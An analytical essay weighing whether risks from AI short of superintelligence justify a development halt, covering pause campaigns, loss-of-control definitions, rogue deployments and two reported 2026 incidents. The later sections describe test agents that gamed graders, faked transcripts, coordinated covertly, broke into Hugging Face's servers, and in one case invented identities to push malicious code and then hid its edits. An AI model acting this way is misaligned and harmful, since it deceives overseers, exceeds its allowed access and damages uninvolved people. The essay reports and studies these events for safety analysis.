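# Does the Risk from AI Short of Superintelligence Justify Halting Its Development?

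## The argument for a halt that does not rest on superintelligence

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have called for a halt to the development of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning that developers would stop building more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Most of these calls rest on superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans and human organisations at virtually every kind of thinking. Nobody has built such a system. A second argument for a halt rests on AI short of superintelligence, which includes every existing model and future models that match skilled people at most tasks or beat them at some. On this view, the risk that such systems could escape human control or help someone commit mass murder is enough by itself to justify a halt.

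### How developers build and use a model

The models at issue are mostly language models. Each consists of weights, usually many billions of numbers, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than a person choosing them by hand. The weights start as random values. The developer feeds in huge amounts of text, the model predicts what comes next, and after each batch the algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. In later stages, the developer rewards answers that human raters like, or solutions that pass an automatic check.

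The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, describes AI models as "grown" and not designed. MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who likens designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. He says the algorithm works on data to produce a network that does things well, but its makers do not understand exactly how it does them. Developers therefore learn what a model will do largely by testing it, and it may behave unexpectedly in situations they did not test. The unexpected behavior that matters most here is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

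Training a leading model takes a large data centre and a lot of money. Running it afterwards is far cheaper, and anyone who has the weights can run as many copies as their computers can handle. Many companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, so that they can refuse requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a model that turns out badly. A company that releases an open-weight model gives up these controls, because anyone can download the weights and the company cannot recall them.

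A model by itself only produces output. It becomes an agent when someone sets it up to take a long series of actions on its own. A surrounding program carries out a command the model wrote, feeds back the result, and prompts it for the next one, perhaps thousands of times. The commands can run software, send messages or use a website. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio foresaw this when language models still had little agency. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, he cited Auto-GPT, an early program of this kind, as proof that people could turn language models into systems that work towards goals. Agents are now ordinary commercial products.

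Developers also use their models before the public can, so harm can begin before any release. Staff test a new model and have it write code and do research, including research on its successor, and the company may never release it. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI* recounts that in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own tests, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models.

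### How calls for a halt came to rest on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the first call for a halt to attract wide attention. The open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It asked for less than later calls did but raised a wider range of concerns. It opens with the risks of AI that has "human-competitive intelligence", and its concerns range from propaganda and job losses to nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, of which at most the last involves superintelligence.

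The institute's answers to critics, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), show how little the letter depended on superintelligence. Systems already on the market would have stayed there, and the pause might have applied to training runs above some threshold of computation. The institute told readers who thought human-level AI was hype that malicious people could do harm with existing systems. Its example was a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model built to design drugs could generate novel biochemical weapons. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. A year later, the institute's co-founder wrote in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had not paused and, if anything, had sped up.

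Some critics thought six months was far too short. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted at the time, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had responded to the letter with an article in *TIME* calling for a complete shutdown of AI scaling. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, gathered signatures from leading researchers and company heads for a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The debate now centred on extinction and the kind of AI that could most plausibly cause it.

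The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it the same day. The institute's announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), gives the text: "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. Over 50,000 people had signed when the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both the American left and right. One signer stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban and no longer for a temporary pause.

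In duration, then, the 2025 statement went well beyond the 2023 letter. In scope it was narrower. Taken literally, it leaves developers free to build anything that falls below superintelligence, and several of the signers whom Hardin quotes say they want powerful AI tools for medicine and science. (The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a somewhat lower bar than the definition given above, so its ban would begin earlier than the word may suggest.)

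Of the arguments for a halt, MIRI's is the most closely tied to superintelligence. MIRI starts by claiming that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level, and it gives several grounds for this. Once people have found a way to automate a mental task, computers have generally gone on to do it far better than any person. In Go, programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest, and a later program, AlphaGo Zero, passed every human player after three days of training from scratch. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Lastly, engineers can rework a digital system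 quickly, and once AI does part of that work, each improvement may speed up the next. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists.

The rest of the argument for a halt is that a system that solves long and difficult problems must pursue its goals persistently, that current training methods cannot reliably give it the right goals, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both the motive and the means to remove humanity as an obstacle. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively, and they want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until someone knows how to align it.

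Weaker systems play a small part in this reasoning. MIRI writes that an AI's resistance to human interference "may only be a nuisance" while the AI is less intelligent than humans, and calls lower levels of capability "passively safe". In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all*, Soares and Yudkowsky answer no and say they worry about what comes later. MIRI writes that the "off switch" it wants governments to build could also help with smaller mishaps, such as bots spreading a flood of misinformation during a health emergency or AIs slowing the internet by getting stuck in loops with one another.

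This omission matters more the longer AI remains near the human level. Go is a favourable example for MIRI, but chess programs took decades to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion. If AI in general takes even a few years to cover the same range, people will spend those years living with very capable systems that are not superintelligent, and will need to know how dangerous they are. MIRI has begun to address this period, arguing in a memo published in late 2026 that agents will likely soon be self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control.

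### The other argument in five premises

Parts of the case for a halt based on weaker AI are scattered through essays and forum debates. In *The best simple argument for Pausing AI* (June 2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, argued from their unreliability. Models at the time broke the rules of chess even though they could recite them, and Marcus reasoned that a system that cannot follow the rules of chess cannot follow laws meant to protect people either. He concluded that perhaps society should pause the spread of such systems into safety-critical work. Several readers replied that this is a reason to restrict the *use* of AI, not to stop developing it. One added that if the problem is unreliability, developers should keep working until they have fixed it.

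Another reader tried to close the gap by supposing that the most capable models are misaligned and may be close to being able to do serious harm. The safe limits on their use, inside the companies as well as outside, would then be so tight that developing them would no longer be worthwhile, and companies might as well stop. Use inside the companies matters, according to a further reply, because agents that write a company's code and guard its data centres are in the position of employees, and could sabotage its safety work or later models.

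Another argument for a halt is based on uncertainty. The essay *Stop AI Now*, by a former student of Bengio's, compares AI development to a train heading for a cliff in fog. It argues that we should start braking now because nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins, a stop would take a long time to negotiate, and every month of delay makes it harder. The essay is about very powerful AI, but the reasoning holds at whatever level the danger begins. A more specific worry is engineered diseases. According to *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, if AI advances gradually, it will add to the danger from these diseases well before it can reliably prevent the worst pandemics.

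Assembled and put in order, the argument looks like this, with a reason to doubt each premise beside it.

1. *AI short of superintelligence sometimes acts against its developers' wishes, or its users can turn it to mass harm.* The misbehaviour on record might amount to errors under odd test conditions, and a malicious user might get little from a model that a textbook or a search engine would not supply.
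2. *Either could cause a catastrophe*, meaning harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of essential systems, from which humanity could recover. People may well be able to find and switch off a system no cleverer than themselves, and a would-be mass murderer needs materials and practical skill as well as advice.
3. *The risk outweighs what the world would lose by stopping.* The risk may be small, while the losses, in medicine and science for instance, may be large.
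4. *A halt would reduce the risk substantially.* Existing models would stay in use, and developers beyond the reach of the halt could carry on.
5. *No cheaper measure would reduce it enough.* Better safeguards, limits on dangerous uses or slower development might remove most of the danger at a fraction of the cost.

Therefore development should halt, whenever superintelligence may come.

The "or" in the first premise joins misuse, in which the system does what a person with harmful aims asks, and misalignment, in which it causes harm nobody asked for. The argument needs only one of these dangers to be serious enough, but evidence for one is seldom evidence for the other, and a remedy may work against only one. A single event can also involve both. Bengio points out that if the recipe for a rogue AI were widely available, one or a few people with genocidal aims would be enough to release one.

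The third premise needs more support here than its counterpart does in MIRI's argument. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 90% hardly needs to consider what a halt would sacrifice, but a catastrophe from which humanity recovers, with a probability that may be quite low, has to be weighed against everything that better AI would bring. Even people who accept much of what MIRI says disagree about the drawbacks of a halt. The blogger Bayesian Investor agrees that there is no ceiling at the human level and still calls a halt "both expensive and risky". The fourth premise faces a complication too, which *Stop AI Now* reports as the more significant opposing argument. Researchers learn most about safety from advanced models, so a halt that comes too early may waste much of the time it provides.

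The argument works only if all five premises are true. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all five together only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The following sections examine the premises in turn. Showing that one is false would not show that development is safe to continue, because the argument from superintelligence has its own premises and would remain.

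## Which systems and which losses of control are meant

The premises are about AI short of superintelligence and people losing control of it. Both expressions are loose enough that the choice of definition can settle the debate. If every AI that can escape its developer counts as a superintelligence, the argument has no cases left to cover. The first premise becomes true but unimportant if people count as losing control whenever an agent ignores an instruction.

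### Where superintelligence begins

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence its usual definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. This definition compares the AI with individual people. The definition given earlier also compares it with human organisations, which sets a higher bar because a company can design and build an airliner and no single person can. The higher bar suits this argument better, since the people who would have to contain a dangerous AI work in companies, police forces and governments.

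Human-level AI, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence, lies well below either bar. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, defines human-level AI as AI that does most cognitive work as well as humans, and superintelligence as AI that does any cognitive work far beyond the human level. Much of the dispute about a halt concerns systems that would fall in the wide gap between the two.

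In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term "powerful AI" for a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work by itself for days or weeks. The computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks the reader to imagine 50 million of them.

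A single copy of the AI Amodei describes might fall short of superintelligence, since something can be smarter than a Nobel laureate without being *greatly* smarter. But the whole country of fifty million copies would be superintelligent. Thinking ten times as fast as people, they would do the mental work of 500 million geniuses, and no human organisation could keep up. Amodei thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He may be right, but this is a warning about superintelligence, so it doesn't support halting development because of the risk from weaker systems.

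Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, defines the systems in his argument about power-seeking AI by three properties rather than by a general comparison with humans. They have advanced capability, meaning they outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also have strategic awareness, meaning a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they would gain from power over people and resources. A system could have all three and still be poor at many things. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini draw on Carlsmith and suggest the word "supercapability" for great skill at the tasks that matter for gaining power. They also describe two ways AI could gain power without it. Capable systems could become very numerous and cooperate, which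 they call "supernumerosity", or people could hand over power because the systems are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

Carlsmith's approach fits existing models better than a single scale from stupid to brilliant, because the models' abilities are so uneven. When Amodei wrote his essay, models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to models. Yet in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, on the errors of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two strongest public models. It gave wrong answers to 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly, where a careful person would have admitted to not knowing. A model with this weakness is plainly short of superintelligence, which has to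 excel at virtually everything.

How much safety this gives us depends on which abilities are weak. A tendency to invent facts may not hinder a system much in breaking into computers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio, points out that escaping human control would require a combination of abilities, including evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking attempts to regain control. Lacking one of these might hold back a system that has all the others. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested two models on the steps of copying themselves to new computers. They did well at obtaining computing power, but their performance on the other steps was much less even. Those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence of what AI can do now, but it shows that an average score can be misleading.

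Copying and speed make it even harder to say which systems count as superintelligent. Bostrom noted early on that artificial minds are easy to copy and that each copy begins with everything its predecessors knew. He later used the term "speed superintelligence", which the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry of the same name, by Pablo, explains as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. By that definition, a system of ordinary human ability is superintelligent if it is fast enough. Under the stricter definition, speed and numbers count only if they let the whole system outthink the best human organisations at nearly everything. Four imaginary systems show the difference this makes.

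A thousand cooperating agents of ordinary skill, even at ten times human speed, amount to about 10,000 people, and plenty of companies and government agencies are larger. They could do a lot of harm, as 10,000 hackers could, but they are nowhere near superintelligence.

A biology tool that designs molecules far better than any living biologist also falls short of superintelligence, because it is good at only one kind of thinking. It has no plans and no picture of the world beyond its molecules, so there is no reason to fear that it will escape. The danger is that someone might ask it for harmful molecules, as researchers did in a 2022 experiment with a model built to design drugs.

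A million copies of an average engineer are the hardest case to classify. At Amodei's speeds they would do the work of 10 to 100 million people, more engineers than any organisation employs. They might well be superhuman at jobs that divide into many small parts, such as searching the world's software for security flaws. At a job that depends on one rare insight, they might be no better than a single copy, because they all share the same gaps. They remain short of superintelligence if they are competent only at engineering, but come close to it, and perhaps reach it, if they are equally competent at everything else. Their abilities also depend on the hardware available. A model that has just escaped to a few rented servers cannot run a million copies, so the same weights might be close to superintelligence in the developer's data centre and far below it outside.

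The last case is an AI that can do the work of the best human AI researchers. Mastering one profession does not make it superintelligent, so if it sabotaged its employer's safety work or hid copies of itself, that would count as a risk from AI short of superintelligence. It might also build a much more capable successor. If that successor is superintelligent and the danger comes from it, the risk counts as one from superintelligence instead.

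### Degrees of lost control

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models defines it in nearly the same words. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, observe that loss of control in this sense has arguably happened already. Models cheat to get high scores on tests, and a coding agent wiped a company's production database after its user explicitly told it to change nothing.

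The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a much higher threshold. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be either extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. The new wording is more useful here because it clearly covers a disaster that humanity overcomes with terrible losses, which is the kind of disaster the argument for a halt is mainly about.

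Stix and colleagues distinguish degrees of loss of control instead of choosing one threshold. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official or widely agreed definitions, and kept the 12 concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then rated these by severity (how many people the event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI and the harmful process it started). The lowest degree, deviation, covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted US government threshold for a national-level event. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as can be, and their example is human extinction.

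The middle category covers both a costly cyberattack and a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, because its upper end, which Stix and colleagues put at roughly $550 trillion for illustration, is almost 400,000 times its lower end. They also use the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so readers cannot distinguish a short, devastating event from a long, milder one on their graph. Extinction is too narrow an example of the top category. Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that people might survive a permanent loss of control and live on indefinitely, marginalized in a world they no longer run.

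The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* measures how far the warning signs have spread. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats, and it tracks seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, the pursuit of goals that a model wrongly generalised from its training, and gradual drift in behaviour.

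| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the signs |
| 1 | Signs in research and controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

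Since the levels track evidence, the world could reach level 4 even if each incident were only a deviation in Apollo's sense. Some events are also hard to place. The break-in at Hugging Face began inside one of OpenAI's own tests but reached another company's real systems, so it fits neither level 1 nor level 2 very well. The institute writes that all seven signs have already appeared, but also that there is no hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. Both can be true, because the signs show that models sometimes behave in ways that would make them difficult to control, but not whether people could regain control of a model that tried to prevent it.

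### Control taken and control given up

In the cases described so far, the AI acts to escape control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this active loss of control, in which the system disables its monitoring, hides what it does or resists shutdown. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions that they stop exercising control, even if no system resists them. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also distinguish sudden from gradual loss and intended from unintended loss. These categories can combine. Active loss of control could be gradual, for instance, if an AI undermined its overseers over several years, or intended, if people who wanted it to succeed helped it.

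Gruetzemacher divides loss-of-control cases by the response they would require. In adversarial cases, an AI works against human control and adapts to countermeasures, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures, up to shutting down power grids. Accidental cases include dependence on AI and groups of AI agents that compete for energy or money too fast for anyone to intervene. Breaking the connections between the agents can stop this competition, and automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges could do that.

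*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of losing control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, a group loses control whenever it can no longer get what it wants, even if no AI has gained control, and AI can cause this through disruption alone. The paper concludes that AI far below superintelligence can make people lose some control, and that this has long been possible.

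Their conclusion supports a halt less than it first appears to. It follows largely from their low threshold for what counts as a loss, and something that has long been possible without ruining us is a weak reason to stop developing AI now. A halt is also an awkward remedy for passive loss in general, because people would go on depending on the models they already have. Limiting what they hand over to AI is a more natural one. The case for a halt therefore has to rest mainly on active loss, together with misuse.

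### Rogue copies, stolen models and obedient ones

The clearest example of active loss is a rogue deployment, in which copies of a model run without the developer's permission and outside its safety measures. The term comes from *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay from Redwood Research, which works on ways to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned. An internal rogue deployment runs in the developer's own data centre. An agent with access to the weights and spare computers might start one by launching a second copy of itself that nobody monitors. An external rogue deployment runs on computers the developer does not control. The distinction matters in an emergency because a company knows where its own data centre is and can shut it down as a last resort.

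Rogue replication occurs when a rogue deployment outside the developer obtains its own computers and money and makes more copies of itself. A model may be able to copy itself without ever having done so against anyone's wishes, and a single hidden copy on one stolen server is a rogue deployment that has not begun to replicate. Redwood Research says that an escape is not yet a catastrophe, because it removes the safeguards but the harm would still have to follow.

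The word "rogue" has another use that is easy to confuse with this one. Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. This definition applies wherever the system runs. Such an AI could in principle cause a catastrophe with all its developer's safety measures still in place, if they failed to catch it. Open-weight models also fit the terminology badly. The developer has allowed everyone to run them, so a copy on a stranger's computer is not rogue, even though the developer can no more monitor or recall it than a stolen one.

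People can also cause rogue deployments. Redwood Research counts copies of a model that thieves run in their own data centre and copies that employees run in secret. If criminals steal a model and it obeys them, control passes from the developer to the criminals. By the test of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is not a loss of control, because someone still controls the model. What the criminals do with it is misuse, and better security against theft might have prevented it even if nobody learns how to align a model.

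An AI that helps its owner commit mass murder is purely a case of misuse, because the owner directs it, could stop it and gets what he asked for. Chin and colleagues say that control is always relative to some person or group, and this owner's victims have certainly lost control of their lives. But describing the crime as an AI escaping human control would suggest the wrong remedy, since making the model more obedient would make matters worse. Amodei also separates such cases from what he calls autonomy risks, and he distinguishes people who want to destroy from a dictator or company that wants to seize power. Misuse can still end in loss of control, for example if the owner tells an agent to spread and accept no further orders, even from him. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people could bring about loss of control by deliberately releasing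 highly autonomous systems.

In an accident, no person wants the harm and the AI is not pursuing an aim of its own. Stix and colleagues call these pure malfunctions and think they would still happen occasionally even if someone solved the alignment problem. Like many other faulty machines, an AI that misreads a sensor and shuts down a power station needs better engineering and a human who can switch it off.

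If an agent breaks its rules and its operators switch it off within a day, the incident is usually a deviation. It supports the first premise, that such systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes, but does little to support the second, that they could cause a catastrophe. It may even count against the second, because the operators were able to switch the agent off. But the incident can be more than a deviation even if the agent runs for less than a day, because persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, covers the harmful process as well as the AI that started it. Switching off an agent does not stop the spread of a virus that it has already persuaded someone to release.

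### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Humanity could recover from the kind of catastrophe the second premise describes. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, is human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Barrett and colleagues also include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, which is much the same. Many writers use one word for both kinds. Bales and colleagues, for example, call any globally devastating harm catastrophic, along with threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Before using experts' estimates of the probability of AI "catastrophe" in an argument about weaker systems, a reader therefore needs to find out which kind the experts meant.

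The size of a disaster does not show how capable the AI behind it was. An engineered disease might in principle kill everyone even if the tool that helped design it could do nothing else, and a superintelligence might cause a blackout that lasts an afternoon. The argument for a halt would be considerably stronger if AI short of superintelligence could cause human extinction, but it does not depend on that.

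### Which combinations the argument needs

The argument for a halt requires a system short of superintelligence and a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. One way is active loss of control, in which a misaligned agent or a set of rogue copies stays outside human control long enough to do damage in the upper part of Apollo's bounded range, even if people later regain control. The other is misuse, whether the people responsible bought access to the model, downloaded it or stole it. Theft is relevant only because of what the thieves might do with the model, and rule-breaking is relevant only as evidence about worse cases.

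Some warnings about AI at or near the human level still depend on superintelligence. A scenario that gives an escaped model millions of fast copies and the data centres to run them already assumes most of Amodei's country of geniuses, and its proponents need to explain how the model acquired them. Redwood Research's examples of a catastrophe include the building of superintelligence, so a rogue deployment might qualify as catastrophic on that ground alone. Another scenario depends on superintelligence because a modest model escapes, hides for some years and does its damage only after making itself superintelligent. The escape may not take great intelligence, but someone who doubts that superintelligence is possible has no reason to fear the damage that is supposed to follow.

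## What AI agents did outside their instructions in 2026

Real incidents now bear on the first half of the first premise, that AI systems sometimes act against their developers' wishes. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents in their tests had attacked real companies or people without being asked to. The facts are now fairly clear, but people disagree about whether they show that the models were misaligned or that the testers were careless.

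### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI published a technical report on it, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an outside account. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do by themselves, wrote that account with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research.

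OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a target program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", secret data that proves the break-in worked. The instructions prohibited any other route and warned that an agent would fail if it took one. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do.

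Many of the tasks had no solution, which neither OpenAI nor the makers of ExploitGym had intended. The makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

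Signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. In May, during training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found the note and began to add their own. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a later test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. By 4 July agents had taken administrator control of the package store and sent it so much traffic that it went down. OpenAI repaired it, wiped the messages and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

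The next day an agent with an impossible task found a new way to leave messages in the store. More than 50 agents were using it within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test had joined, and they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents claimed jobs and vetoed each other's plans. After one accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign important messages cryptographically.

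The agents spent most of this effort trying to fool a grader that OpenAI did not use. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check their transcripts, the logs of what each agent wrote and did, for cheating. They therefore set about faking their transcripts, replacing the target programs with easier ones, and finding out how the grading worked. Some thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests with clues about the grader.

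On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other work to help. About 700 agents joined in, over 90% of those then active on the message board. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster of machines, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also altered code in one private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's product. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. Along the way, agents used an account at another company for storage and broke into an application that a customer of the cloud service Modal was running. OpenAI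 reports no effect on its customers' data.

The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think some unknown outside process killed them. Activity had already fallen a long way when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the lockout, following an alert about something else. Agents running on a different unreleased model had used keys left behind by the earlier ones to regain administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and OpenAI told the public on the 21st.

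### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Models of this kind write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators could read it. The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents (an agent could have several reasons). OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues describe the main motive differently, though on both accounts the agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI describes it simply as an attempt to find the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the grader mattered more, since many agents were already confident that their task had no answer.

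The agents also knew that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another rejected the idea as manipulating a real person, and the first dropped it. But such concerns seldom changed what agents did. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

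At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked results, all of them small and obvious trials of the technique. The agents' reasoning about this was aimed at the automatic grader, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the faked results in at least 96 of the transcripts it gave the investigators. Perhaps the monitors use a different record, but OpenAI should explain the discrepancy, because monitoring is of little use if agents can rewrite what the monitors read.

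The investigation has serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed with the company on seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the conduct, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not run the research model that did most of the hacking. They had some 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and its accounts tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators say they cannot rule out that it lied to them.

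The number of agents on the message board is more reliable than the breakdown of their motives, because the number comes from searching the logs for a fixed string, while the breakdown depends on Sol's judgement. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid scaring companies away from future investigations, but they stand by their conclusions.

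### Fake identities in a British government test

AISI had its own incident less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which seven models tried to find protected data in simulated computer networks. AISI left the internet connected so that agents could download tools, and had the developers' hacking filters switched off. AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

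In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had set up. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, and has found no resulting harm. It adds that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on the vigilance of individual people.

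The agent had attacked the project because it mistakenly believed it was part of the test. The evidence on how far it understood that the people were real is mixed, as AISI said in August. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes the agent's reasoning. Early on, it ruled out one method because causing harm in the real world was "completely off the table". Later, after wavering over whether it was in a simulation, it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on.

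In October AISI published the results of an experiment designed to settle the question. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and let it continue from there. In some versions they edited the summary to say clearly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked, the model often agreed that going ahead would be harmful, and in the runs where it was free to act it attacked anyway. It often justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, but it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI describes this as motivated reasoning, because a model that was merely confused should make both mistakes.

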